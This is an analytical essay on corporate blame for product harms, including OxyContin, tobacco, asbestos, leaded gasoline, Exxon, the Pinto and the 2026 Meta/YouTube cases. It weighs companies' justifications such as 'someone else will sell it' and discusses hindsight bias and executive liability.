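Other manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies also supplied the opioids behind the epidemic. Opioid settlements across the industry exceed $50 billion, including $5 billion from Johnson & Johnson, according to *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*. These sums are a poor measure of blame because they also reflect what each company could afford and how much it feared a trial.

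Traffickers are directly responsible for selling the heroin and illicit fentanyl that now account for most of the deaths, but the epidemic's later stages are connected to the first. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. Some people who abused the old tablets switched to heroin, and large differences in heroin and fentanyl deaths then emerged between the two groups of states. The new tablet was a reasonable safety measure, though it came fourteen years after the launch, when many people were already addicted.

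### The Sacklers as directors and owners

Members of the Sackler family sat on Purdue's board for most of this period and had the power to change how the company sold its drugs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations* sets out the government's allegations against five of them, Richard, David, Mortimer D.A., Kathe and Jonathan. The government alleged that they knew in 2012 that the legitimate market for Purdue's opioids had shrunk, but asked executives to win back the lost sales. It alleged that they then approved a programme called "Evolve to Excellence", which sent sales representatives more often to doctors who were already prescribing up to 25 times as much OxyContin as their peers.

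The family paid $225 million to settle these civil claims, and no court has decided whether they are true. If they are, the directors were at least reckless. An unusually high number of opioid prescriptions can have an innocent explanation, such as a cancer clinic, but a company with Purdue's record should have checked for one before sending more salespeople.

From 2008 to 2018 Purdue paid the family about $10.7 billion. The Sacklers say nearly half went to taxes on behalf of the business, which would leave them with more than $5 billion. The payments began the year after the first conviction and continued through almost all of the second offence. Owners may normally take profits out of a solvent company, and much of this money came from lawful prescriptions, but the government alleged that some of the transfers were meant to keep money from future creditors. Under the bankruptcy plan, the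 family will return up to $7 billion over 15 years. In October 2026 Richard Sackler and his wife lost a bid to stop the sale of their Connecticut mansion to help fund the settlement (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

The Sacklers have consistently denied wrongdoing. David Sackler told a House committee in December 2020 that he had acted legally and ethically, and Kathe Sackler said she could find nothing she would have done differently, given what she knew at the time. In bankruptcy court in 2021, Richard Sackler answered no when asked whether he, his family or Purdue bore any responsibility for the opioid crisis.

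The Sacklers' defence has some force. The FDA approved the drug and its label, managers assured the board that the company was obeying the law, and OxyContin made up only a small share of opioid prescriptions. Prosecutors with access to millions of documents have never charged a Sackler with a crime. A director cannot watch every sales call and is entitled to rely on honest reports from managers.

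That defence is strongest for the 1990s and for relatives who took little part in running the company. It is much weaker after 2007, because directors whose managers have just admitted to a fraud have good reason to check what those managers tell them. The market-share argument also counts a high-strength OxyContin tablet the same as a much weaker pill, and it leaves out sales of other oxycodone products that the marketing may have caused, for which Alpert and colleagues found evidence. Richard Sackler's flat denial is the least convincing part, because it covers Purdue as well as the family, and Purdue had pleaded guilty the year before.

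### Blaming the users

Purdue's critics argue that blaming people who misused the drug was a strategy for protecting sales. Richard Sackler's 2001 email supports this view, because in it he proposed what the company should do about abusers as well as giving his opinion of them. The change to the label line in 2000 had a similar effect: if OxyContin resisted abuse when "used properly", any abuse could be blamed on the user. As late as 2018, a Purdue lawyer blamed doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and third parties who supplied people without valid ones, and said that Purdue had "no control over those persons".

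This argument is partly right, since many people who died had never had a prescription for OxyContin, and some broke the law to get it. But Purdue had told doctors that the tablets were hard to abuse and unattractive to addicts, so it bore some responsibility for the abuse when that claim proved false. Its argument also left out patients who took the pills as directed and became dependent. In May 2000 Purdue's medical department reported at least three calls in two days about patients who could not stop taking OxyContin without withdrawal symptoms. One was taking 10 mg every twelve hours. The sales force was telling doctors that patients could simply stop at a much higher dose.

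## The justifications companies gave and whether they hold

Like many other companies, Purdue blamed the people its product harmed. Companies in otherwise very different industries have used the same few arguments. Most of these arguments hold in some circumstances, so they need to be checked against the facts of each case.

### How people excuse the harm they do

The psychologist Albert Bandura held that most people behave well partly because they would think badly of themselves if they didn't. They can still do serious harm, without giving up their standards, if they find a way of looking at it that stops the self-reproach. Bandura called this moral disengagement. *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions*, a study of Chilean adolescents, lists the eight mechanisms in his theory. Most of them are easy to match to the six cases:

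| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy purpose | Industry speakers in 1925 called the lead additive essential to progress |
| Euphemistic labelling | Mild words hide the harm | "Light" cigarettes |
| Advantageous comparison | Others do worse | Tobacco managers complained that drinks and car firms had it easier |
| Displacement of responsibility | Someone in authority decided | Cigarette makers said a federal agency had approved their labels |
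| Diffusion of responsibility | Everyone did a small part | Ford's departments each followed their own routines |
| Distortion of consequences | The harm is small or doubtful | The Tobacco Institute claimed an error in a study it knew was correct |
| Dehumanization | The victims are less than fully human | No clear example, though Purdue's talk of "abusers" comes close |
| Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves | Tobacco's expert witnesses said smokers had always known the danger |

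The tobacco managers worked for British American Tobacco and gave their opinions to a market research firm. According to *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, they felt "resentment and frustration" at the public debate and thought that mere "views" about smoking had come to be treated as facts. They seem to have been sincere, as Bandura's theory would predict.

White, Bandura and Bero (2009), in *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, looked for the mechanisms of moral disengagement in four industries: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (the raw material of PVC plastic) and the dusty trades that cause silicosis. They coded internal documents and public statements about the industries' research for each mechanism. The historians Markowitz and Rosner supplied the documents from the three industries other than tobacco. All but one of the mechanisms appeared in every industry.

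The study was part of a larger project at the University of California, San Francisco. *Corporate Strategies* explains that some people wanted to ban tobacco money from research simply because it was immoral, so the team asked whether other industries justified themselves differently. Apparently they mostly did not, which makes tobacco look less exceptional than its critics thought.

But the coding identifies the form of an argument, and a true argument can have the same form as a false one. A company falsely accused of poisoning people would also dispute the harm and point to the good its product does. All four industries in the study had harmful products, so the study can't show how often innocent companies make these arguments. Some psychologists also object that weighing one principle against another is an ordinary part of moral thinking. A doctor who prescribes a drug with nasty side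 effects justifies a harm by a worthy purpose, and nobody thinks the doctor is wrong to do so.

### Reasons and rationalizations

A reason is a consideration that could have changed the decision, while a rationalization protects a decision already made. The same statement can be either. Suppose the manager of a heater company says that fires are too rare to justify a recall. He has given a reason if he would have ordered the recall at ten fires a year, but a rationalization if he would have found another argument at ten fires and another at fifty.

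The philosopher James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, similarly distinguishes two kinds of arms dealer. Both tell the public that their sales to a brutal regime make no difference, because the regime could buy the weapons elsewhere. One checks this beforehand and refuses any sale that would make a difference. The other sells regardless and makes the claim afterwards if it happens to be true.

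A company's honesty in giving a reason therefore doesn't determine whether the reason is good, since even a rationalization can be sound by luck. The first thing to check is whether the premises were true.

### Harm is not proved

Companies argued that they could keep selling a product until somebody showed that it hurt people. This is reasonable if an independent researcher is looking hard for the harm, the harm would show up fairly soon, and the company will accept the result. Kehoe applied this rule to leaded gasoline, where it failed mainly because the industry funded most of the research into the harm.

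The tobacco companies were never going to accept evidence that smoking was harmful. The European Environment Agency notes that their strategies hardly changed between the early 1950s, when they disputed the harm to smokers, and the 1990s, when they disputed the harm from secondhand smoke. One strategy was to change the standards for scientific research. A company that can raise the standard of proof whenever the evidence improves can always say that the harm is unproven.

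### The benefits outweigh the harm

The premises here are that the product does more good than harm and that such a product is worth selling. The argument also depends on there being no safer way to get the same good, a premise companies tend to leave out.

A product whose benefits outweigh its harms can still leave the public worse off than an alternative would. Suppose one fuel additive is worth $100 million a year to drivers and does $30 million of harm, while another is worth $90 million and does $2 million of harm. The first has a net benefit of $70 million a year, but the second's is $18 million higher. General Motors' own researchers had found that alcohol stopped engine knock, so the makers of leaded gasoline needed to compare lead with alcohol. The argument that benefits outweigh harms is much stronger for OxyContin given to a patient dying of cancer, because the benefit is large,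 the patient also bears the risk, and the main alternatives are also opioids.

### The users chose it

One justification is that adults may accept a danger they understand, so a company does not wrong its users by selling them a product whose danger they understood. A company that sells paragliders can usually make this argument honestly, provided that its customers freely choose to fly and do not endanger anyone else.

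Clarence Borel, the Texas insulation worker, knew only that asbestos dust was bad for him. He had accepted an unpleasant job, but nobody had told him that the dust could kill him. The argument that people accepted the risk is little stronger for smokers, because the companies misled them and they were addicted to nicotine.

### It is legal

Companies argued that the law permitted their product and lawmakers had already decided which dangers were acceptable, so a company that obeyed the law had done its part. This argument has force when a regulator has seen the company's evidence and reached its own judgment, because a company is not obviously better placed than a government to decide how safe a car should be.

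Complying with the law is a much weaker defense if nobody in government has considered the danger. No federal standard covered fuel leaks in rear-end crashes when Ford launched the Pinto. A company also can't fairly treat the rules as society's considered judgment while it is working to keep them weak, as Ford was.

### Other people misuse it

A company that sells kitchen knives is not to blame for stabbings, because it did not intend or encourage them and could not have prevented them without depriving everyone else of knives. All of these reasons matter, and Purdue's lawyer relied on the last when he said the company had "no control" over the people who diverted its pills.

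Purdue chose which doctors its salespeople visited, even though it could not control what happened to a tablet on the street. Ending visits to doctors it had good reason to suspect of diversion would have harmed honest patients very little.

### If we don't, someone else will

Companies argued that they could keep selling a product because rivals would sell it if they stopped. Stopping would therefore protect nobody, they said, and a company cannot have a duty to make a sacrifice that protects nobody. This is the hardest of the justifications to answer, and AI developers now use a version of it.

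The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or a torturer could give the same excuse, since someone else can always be found for those jobs too. Few people would accept it from them, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for anyone who judges actions by their consequences.

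According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, Glover accepts that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference. He objects that people assume far too easily that their acts make no difference.

#### Small shares of a large harm

Sometimes an act makes a difference too small for anybody to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who come upon 100 villagers at lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's bowl, which contains 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are just as hungry as they were the week before.

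Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total, or one lunch, and calls this the principle of divisibility. The principle applies well to pollution. Americans alive in 2015 had lost an estimated 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure. If gasoline caused half of that loss, a company that sold 1% of the leaded gasoline was responsible for about 4 million of the lost points. That is about 0.013 points per person, too little for any test to detect in one child.

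*Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) describes a harder example, a lawn that will be ruined if enough people walk across it. If hundreds of people will cross it anyway, one more walker may do no further damage, so there may be no extra harm to assign to that person. Exhaust fumes are more like the beans than the ruined lawn, because more lead generally does more damage.

#### Whether rivals would really fill the gap

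Companies that say someone else will do it are making a claim about a market, and they rarely check it. In 2014, after police in Hong Kong used British tear gas on protesters, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said, "They could buy CS gas from the US." Christensen replies that the existence of another supplier proves very little. The seller also has to know how much the other supplier can deliver, when and at what price, and whether its government might block the sale. Customers usually have a reason for choosing their supplier, so he thinks a seller should presume at first that its sale makes a difference.

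Price matters even if every rival is eager to sell. When one company withdraws, the price rises. Rivals then produce more, but customers also buy less. For a small change, the share of the lost sales that nobody replaces is roughly

*d* / (*d* + *s*),

where *d* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases after a given price rise, and *s* is the percentage by which rivals raise their output. Suppose a 10% rise makes smokers buy 4% fewer cigarettes and makes rivals produce 16% more. The share is then 4/20, or 20%. A company that stopped selling 10 billion cigarettes a year would reduce smoking by about 2 billion. At the lifelong smoker's average risk of 1 in 584,000 per cigarette, this would prevent about 3,400 deaths for each year's sales. These responses to price are invented, but replacement is complete only if customers ignore the price or rivals can expand at no extra cost.

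Overdose deaths rose more slowly in the five states whose three-copy prescription forms held back OxyContin than they did elsewhere. This is evidence against the claim that when one company sells less, others always fill the gap. The evidence is rough because the forms also discouraged some rival drugs, but the makers of hydrocodone were mostly free to sell more.

The claim that a rival would have done the same also applies only to what a rival could supply. Other companies could have sold most of Exxon's oil, but they could not have backed its chief executive's doubts about climate change with Exxon's scientific reputation.

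#### How joining in speeds things up

Even if a rival would eventually have sold the product, a company that sells it first makes the harm start sooner. If the rival would have launched in three years, launching now adds three years of harm, and the company's success may persuade the rival to launch in one year instead.

Glover calls effects of this kind spirals, in which the number of people who do something influences how many others do it, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Refusals can spiral too. A scientist who turns down weapons work on principle makes the work slightly less respectable, and can criticise it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a family to feed might achieve almost nothing by refusing, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A market leader's refusal is more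 like Russell's. If Johns-Manville had announced in 1935 that it was leaving the asbestos trade because the dust was killing its workers, its rivals could hardly have carried on as before.

Companies in a race also help make one another's excuses true. Each can say that the other will go ahead, and each is right as long as both reason this way. They could escape by agreeing to stop or by asking the government for a rule that binds them both. Competition law limits what rivals may agree to, but when it suited the cigarette makers in 1953, they agreed not to advertise their brands as less dangerous than others.

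#### When being replaceable is a good defence

William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defends a careful version of the argument. He imagines Sophie, who takes a well-paid engineering job at a petrochemical company to give much of her salary to charity. Another engineer would have taken the job and caused at least as much pollution, so nobody is worse off because of her, and the people her donations help are better off. His real example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews.

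MacAskill sets demanding conditions. Sophie must do no more harm than her replacement would, or do enough good to make up for it, and she must not intend the harm. He also excludes jobs such as contract killing. His argument works best for a single job, because the company will employ one engineer in that post, whoever takes it. A market has no fixed number of posts, so a new seller can increase total sales. A company following Schindler's example would sell less than its replacement would have, but Purdue more than doubled its sales force.

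#### Responsibility for what one did

Suppose that rivals would have replaced every sale. The philosopher Victor Tadros, whom Christensen discusses, tests this with an example. A soldier who is about to kill a villager offers to let Jim do it instead, and to reward him with some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. If Jim accepts, the villager will be no worse off and Jim will enjoy the jellybeans. Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill the villager.

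Christensen notes that Jim, unlike most arms dealers, has to kill the villager to get his reward. A dealer would be just as rich if a fire destroyed the weapons the day after delivery. Similarly, a cigarette company does not need its customers to die. But Christensen also suggests that there is something disrespectful about treating other people's vulnerability as a chance to profit. A funeral director also profits from a death, but by making it easier to bear, while an arms dealer profits by making the victims' situation possible.

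Glover distrusts people who refuse to take part in an evil merely to keep their own hands clean. In the original story about Jim, which Bernard Williams invented, the soldier will spare nineteen other villagers if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, the nineteen pay for his clear conscience. That is a strong objection to Jim's refusal but a weak one to a company's. If rivals would replace all its sales, the public is no worse off when it withdraws, and the main cost is its own lost profit. (Its workers may lose their jobs, which is a better reason for hesitating.)

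If a competitor would have taken a company's place, I think the company would have done less good by stopping, but it still did the harm that happened. If being replaceable removed responsibility, two companies that could each have replaced the other would both be innocent of the harm they did to their customers.

#### Who uses the excuse

People seem to use the excuse more readily for some acts than for others. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments in which participants could pass up a selfish gain, knowing that someone else might take it. A 2017 draft reported that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm clearly marked the selfish act as immoral, but that without such a norm they were more inclined to be selfish if someone else would have been. The published version reports only that the data are consistent with a clear norm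 limiting the excuse. In a study of consumers, Danzer and Holzmann found that such excuses made selfish choices seem more common and more acceptable.

If these results hold outside the laboratory, an industry that disputes the harm its product does may also be protecting this excuse. No clear norm can form against selling a product while the public is unsure whether it is dangerous.

### We are the more responsible seller

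An extension of the last argument is that someone will sell the product anyway, so it is better for a safer company to sell it. This holds if the company really is safer, stays safer under pressure to compete, and takes sales from less safe companies instead of finding new customers.

"Light" cigarettes failed on the first two conditions. Smokers took in about as much tar from them as from ordinary brands. A cigarette that is slightly safer can still increase total harm if enough of its buyers would otherwise have quit. Suppose a new brand carries 20% less risk, and 100 smokers switch to it. If all of them would have kept smoking their old brand, the switch prevents a fifth of the harm. If 30 of them would have quit, the switch increases the harm, because 100 people smoking the new brand suffer as much harm as 80 smoking the old one, and only 70 would have kept smoking.

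The last condition is the hardest to judge in advance. MacAskill warns that a person who takes a high-paying job for unselfish reasons may gradually adopt his colleagues' values. A company runs a similar risk, because its owners can replace cautious managers who keep losing sales.

### Telling a reason from a rationalization

One way to test these arguments is to ask whether the company would accept them from someone else. Johns-Manville and the other sponsors of the Saranac experiments argued that they owned the results because they had paid for the work. If a supplier had sold Johns-Manville a boiler that might explode and withheld the test results for the same reason, Johns-Manville would probably have sued.

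It also helps to ask what evidence would make the company stop. A company with a genuine answer can write it down before the results come in and name a reviewer it doesn't pay. Kehoe's promise about leaded gasoline didn't specify how much evidence would be enough or who would decide. If the company has relied on the argument for years, its records should show times when it gave up a sale because of that argument.

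Some justifications work only if the people at risk never hear them. Kenneth Smith, the Johns-Manville doctor, argued against telling workers that they had asbestosis. He could not have made that argument to those workers without revealing that they had the disease.

A company that blames competitive pressure from its rivals should want a rule that binds all of them. Ford used its 1973 cost memo to attack a proposed standard that would have applied to every carmaker in the country. Under that standard, no rival could have undercut Ford by leaving out the $11 part.

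## What companies were blamed for, and how the blame was established

The six cases involve three kinds of wrongdoing: imposing an unjustified risk on people, deceiving them about it, and obstructing people who try to limit it, such as regulators and independent scientists. A company can commit one without the others. A factory that openly vents poison over a town imposes a risk but deceives nobody. A cigarette maker could print honest warnings on its packs while bribing officials to block a smoking ban.

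### Which wrongs the courts punished

| Case | Imposing the risk | Deceiving people | Obstructing limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | The government failed to prove that companies held back safer designs | 2006 racketeering ruling, with orders to stop and correct the lies | $2.75 million fine on Philip Morris for failing to preserve evidence |
| Asbestos | Compensation large enough to bankrupt many producers | Courts mostly treated silence as a failure to warn | No separate penalty for suppressing the Saranac results |
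| Leaded gasoline | No comparable penalty | No comparable penalty | Innospec's guilty pleas over bribes in 2010 |
| Exxon | Damages suits pending | Exxon won in 2019; other suits pending | No penalty so far |
| Ford Pinto | $3.5 million in punitive damages; acquittal on criminal charges | No separate penalty | No penalty for lobbying against a fuel leak rule |
| OxyContin | No conviction for selling the drug as such | 2007 guilty plea and $600 million | 2020 guilty plea, partly for misleading the DEA |

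Courts mostly made companies compensate the people injured by the risks they took, and punished companies mainly for lying. The clearest exception is Ford, which was ordered to pay punitive damages for the risk itself. New York's loss to Exxon shows that a deception claim fails if the state can't identify a false statement.

Lies are easier to punish than unjustified risks, partly because they are easier to prove. A prosecutor can compare a press release with a company memo from the same year. Proving that a risk was unjustified means arguing about the product's benefits, the cost of each precaution and what customers would have accepted, and the product's legality helps the company. Obstruction is harder still to punish, because the US Constitution protects most lobbying, however selfish. Courts punished obstruction mainly where a company had also lied, paid bribes or failed to keep evidence.

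There is also a moral case for the courts' ranking. Any company can avoid lying, even though none can make every product safe, and honesty costs it only the sales it would have won by deceit. Lying about a danger is therefore almost always wrong, while taking a risk may be justified. But being more certain that an act is wrong doesn't make the act worse. A company that openly releases fumes that kill 100 neighbours a year has done something worse than one that lies about a minor rash, though the second company would be in more trouble under fraud law.

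Obstructing regulation probably deserves more blame than it gets. A company that delays a rule can do far more harm than its own product does, as with climate lobbying, because the rule would have bound its rivals too. Opposing a rule is not wrong in itself, since some rules are bad. In its 1973 cost memo, Ford at least argued openly to a regulator that could check the figures. Opposition becomes a serious wrong when a company uses false evidence, hides what it has found, or privately believes the rule is worth its cost.

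### From harm to blame

Epidemiology, the study of disease in whole populations, can establish that a product harms people, but not what the seller knew. Outsiders have usually needed an insider's help to find that out. Harley Copp provided it in the Pinto case, and a paralegal named Merrell Williams did so for tobacco by secretly copying thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's papers. The copies reached newspapers and a professor at the University of California, San Francisco in 1994, and the university put them online the next year.

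Journalists can make such material public quickly, but they can also get it wrong, as Dowie did with the Pinto cost memo. Lawyers can then use discovery to obtain files that no insider copied, and public archives let people with no stake in the lawsuit read them. Readers can also use archives to correct misplaced blame, since anyone who reads the full Pinto memo can see that it concerns rollovers.

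The whole process took a few years in some cases and half a century in others:

| Case | An early strong warning | Landmark outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1950: studies link smoking to lung cancer | 2006: racketeering ruling | 56 years |
| Asbestos | Mid-1930s: doctors accept that the dust is hazardous | 1973: *Borel* | Nearly 40 years |
| Leaded gasoline | 1925: Henderson warns of slow poisoning | 1976: a court lets the EPA cut lead | 51 years |
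| Exxon | 1977: a company scientist briefs managers | 2015: journalists publish internal documents; no judgment against the company yet | 38 years to publication |
| Ford Pinto | 1972: Lilly Gray's fatal crash | 1978: *Grimshaw* verdict | 6 years |
| OxyContin | 2000: Maine's federal prosecutor writes to doctors | 2007: first guilty plea | 7 years |

The starting dates are debatable, but the gap between the fast cases and the slow ones is too large to depend on them. Counting from the scientific consensus of 1964, for example, would cut tobacco's delay, but only to 42 years. A burning car or an overdose is obvious within minutes, and investigators can trace it to a product. Asbestosis appears so slowly that blame would have taken time to establish even if the industry had been honest. Companies lengthened the delay by controlling the research and disputing the results.

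### How blame moved from victims to companies

For a long time, much of the blame fell on the people who got hurt. Jurors tended to think smokers had chosen their habit, and Purdue blamed "abusers".

Evidence of addiction weakened this view, and so did the documents, which showed how hard companies had worked to influence the choice. Blaming the victims also became harder when they included people who had made no choice, such as the children of smokers.

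It also mattered who sued. In the 1990s, US states sued cigarette makers for the cost of treating sick smokers. When a smoker sued, a company could tell the jury that the smoker had known the risks, but that defense didn't fit a state seeking to recover its own costs. States and cities later sued opioid companies on similar grounds, which shifted attention from one patient's conduct to millions of prescriptions.

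### Judging after the fact

People who judge these companies today know how each case turned out. Knowing an outcome tends to make people overestimate how likely it was and how easily others could have foreseen it, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested its effect on a negligence case. They played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford undergraduates. It described a new drawbridge in Duluth that might trap ice and debris in winter and flood the riverbank. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge in time. The students were split into three groups:

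- **Foresight:** students heard a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire a winter operator.
- **Hindsight:** students heard the same evidence as a trial. The city had hired nobody, a flood had damaged a bakery, and the owner was suing.
- **Hindsight with a warning:** students heard the trial, but the judge also told them about the influence of hindsight and asked them to consider other ways things could have turned out.

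All three groups had to apply the same legal test, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it was expected to prevent. For example, the city should have hired a $50,000 operator to prevent $1 million of flood damage if the chance of a flood was above 5%.

*When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (Temple Law School, 2023) reports that only 24% of the foresight group thought the city should hire an operator, but 56.9% of the students in the two hindsight groups thought it should have. The judge's warning made no significant difference. A city that followed the foresight majority's advice and went into the winter without an operator would have lost its case before most of the hindsight students. The sample was small, but Bigus and Georgiou cite later studies that also found people judged a defendant more negligent when they knew the outcome.

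An accident can, however, be real evidence about the risk. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for failing to consider this systematically. Suppose a switch fails either one time in ten or one time in a thousand, and both rates seem equally likely. If the first switch tested fails, the chance that the higher rate is the true one rises from 50% to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 99%.

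After the failure, a juror can reasonably conclude that the switch was dangerous, but would be wrong to assume that the company had the same evidence beforehand.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten experiments with 2,043 people and found that the most effective of several ways to reduce the bias was to have an expert state how likely the harm had been before it happened. A company's own records can serve a similar purpose. Exxon's projections include dates and numbers, so we can tell what its scientists expected in 1982 without relying on hindsight. The cigarette makers have even less reason to complain of hindsight bias, because they kept denying the danger while their customers were dying from it.

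Hindsight is a bigger problem with Leroy Gardner's first mouse experiment, which looks more damning now that asbestos is known to cause cancer. Legal discovery can make the problem worse, because a jury sees the one warning that came true but not the hundreds about faults that never hurt anyone.

### Two companies, one disaster

Suppose two companies each sell a heater with an untested switch, and each has been told there is a one-in-ten chance that its switch is dangerous. One company's switches turn out to be safe, but the other's start fires that kill twelve people. The second company will face lawsuits and public anger, while the first will probably never hear about its switches again, even though the managers of both made the same decision on the same evidence. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Blame seems to depend on the outcome, but people also believe that nobody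 deserves blame for what they couldn't control.

When people compare a lucky and an unlucky person side by side, most seem to judge them by what each could control. Kneer and Skoczeń cite earlier work, including Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck*, in which the great majority judged the two identically. Outcomes matter more when people see only one case, as jurors do. In Kneer and Skoczeń's first experiment, people blamed a farmer more when a flood killed her workers, largely because the deaths made the flood seem more foreseeable. But they also wanted to punish her more for the deaths, even after the researchers accounted for how likely the flood and how negligent the farmer seemed. Nobes (2023) likewise found that people usually reserve heavy punishment for cases in which someone was careless and the result was bad.

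I think the two heater companies deserve the same blame for their decision, but only the second has victims to compensate. This is fair in one sense, since each company faced the same one-in-ten chance of having to pay compensation when it shipped the heaters. The worse unfairness is that nobody investigates the lucky company, so its managers may conclude that they were right and take the same risk again.

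Luck matters less when a company harms people steadily and on a large scale. A cigarette maker with millions of customers could not have hoped that none of them would get cancer. Luck matters most when the danger is a single rare disaster, because the disaster will never happen at most companies that risk it.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman whom her lawyers called Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and testified that social media had damaged her self-worth and that she had developed depression. A federal law known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked the design of the products, including endless feeds and videos that play automatically.

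Some of the strongest evidence came from Meta's files. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes a document advising that to "win big with teens" the company "must bring them in as tweens". According to another document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These two documents are better evidence that Meta wanted young users than that it knew its design made them ill. Kaley's lead lawyer pointed the jury to other documents that he said showed executives knew of the harm.

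The companies mainly disputed causation. They said no scientific proof linked social media to mental illness, and they pointed to records of abuse in Kaley's home. Meta added that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said it was more like television, and that she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*. This defence was more plausible than the cigarette makers' version, because depression has many causes and it is very hard to know how one person's life would have gone without Instagram. But on causation, the law required Kaley to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, even if it was not the only cause or the main one.

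After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that it was. It also found that both companies knew their platforms could be dangerous for minors and failed to warn them adequately, according to Desmarais, in *Meta and YouTube made addictive products that harmed young people*. Because the jury decided that they had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", it could add punitive damages:

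| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| **Total** | **$3 million** | **$3 million** | **$6 million** |

The trial judge refused in June to order a new trial. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so the verdict is not final.

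The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The amount fits the pattern of heavier penalties for deception, though a state suing on behalf of its whole public can expect a larger sum than a woman suing alone.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Deception was also central to a larger case, against Meta. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. State attorneys general investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026, but *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta settled in the second week. Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states, and the judge approved the deal the day it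 was announced, 26 August, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Meta must also change its products. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for children across Instagram and Facebook, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and checks by an independent auditor. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms, the limit on each platform falls to one hour. This clause addresses the concern that children will move to a rival's app.

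The payment is large for a consumer protection case but small for Meta. It equals about a month of the company's 2025 revenue and 1.17% of its market value (Hong, 2026, *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement*). Florida refused to join the settlement, and its attorney general called the sum "weak" (Law360, *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*).

Colorado's attorney general welcomed the settlement as Meta's decision "to accept responsibility", while Meta (2026) described it as building on its "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers. The settlement came before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify, and the Oakland jury never decided which account was more accurate.

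## When executives answer personally

Meta, not its executives, is paying the settlement with the states, and most such cases end the same way. Few executives in the six cases faced criminal charges, and hardly any went to prison. In 2014, a British court jailed three former executives of Innospec, which made the lead additive, but their crime was bribing foreign officials to buy it.

### Why prosecutors seldom charge executives

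Large companies divide decisions among many people. A court can convict the company by combining what its employees knew, but it can't imprison one of them for what the others knew.

Most serious crimes also require proof, beyond reasonable doubt, of what the particular defendant knew or intended. Chief executives mostly read summaries and settle delicate matters in conversation. They can often say, sometimes truthfully, that a lawyer or a specialist approved the decision.

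Executives can also afford to fight criminal charges. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, lets a company pay an executive's legal bills as they arise. Prosecutors who interfere with these payments can lose the case. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 former partners and employees of the accounting firm KPMG because the government had pressed the firm to stop paying for their lawyers. Innocent executives need this protection, but few defendants in ordinary criminal cases have anything like it.

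Settlements suit both sides. The prosecutor gets a large sum without the risk of a trial, and the managers who negotiate for the company are spending shareholders' money, possibly to keep themselves out of court. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied about 300 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors deferred or dropped charges against a company. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of those cases.

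### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Unusually, US food and drug law allows a court to convict an executive without proof that the executive knew about the offence. This rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, applies to certain public-welfare offences that the executive had the power to prevent.

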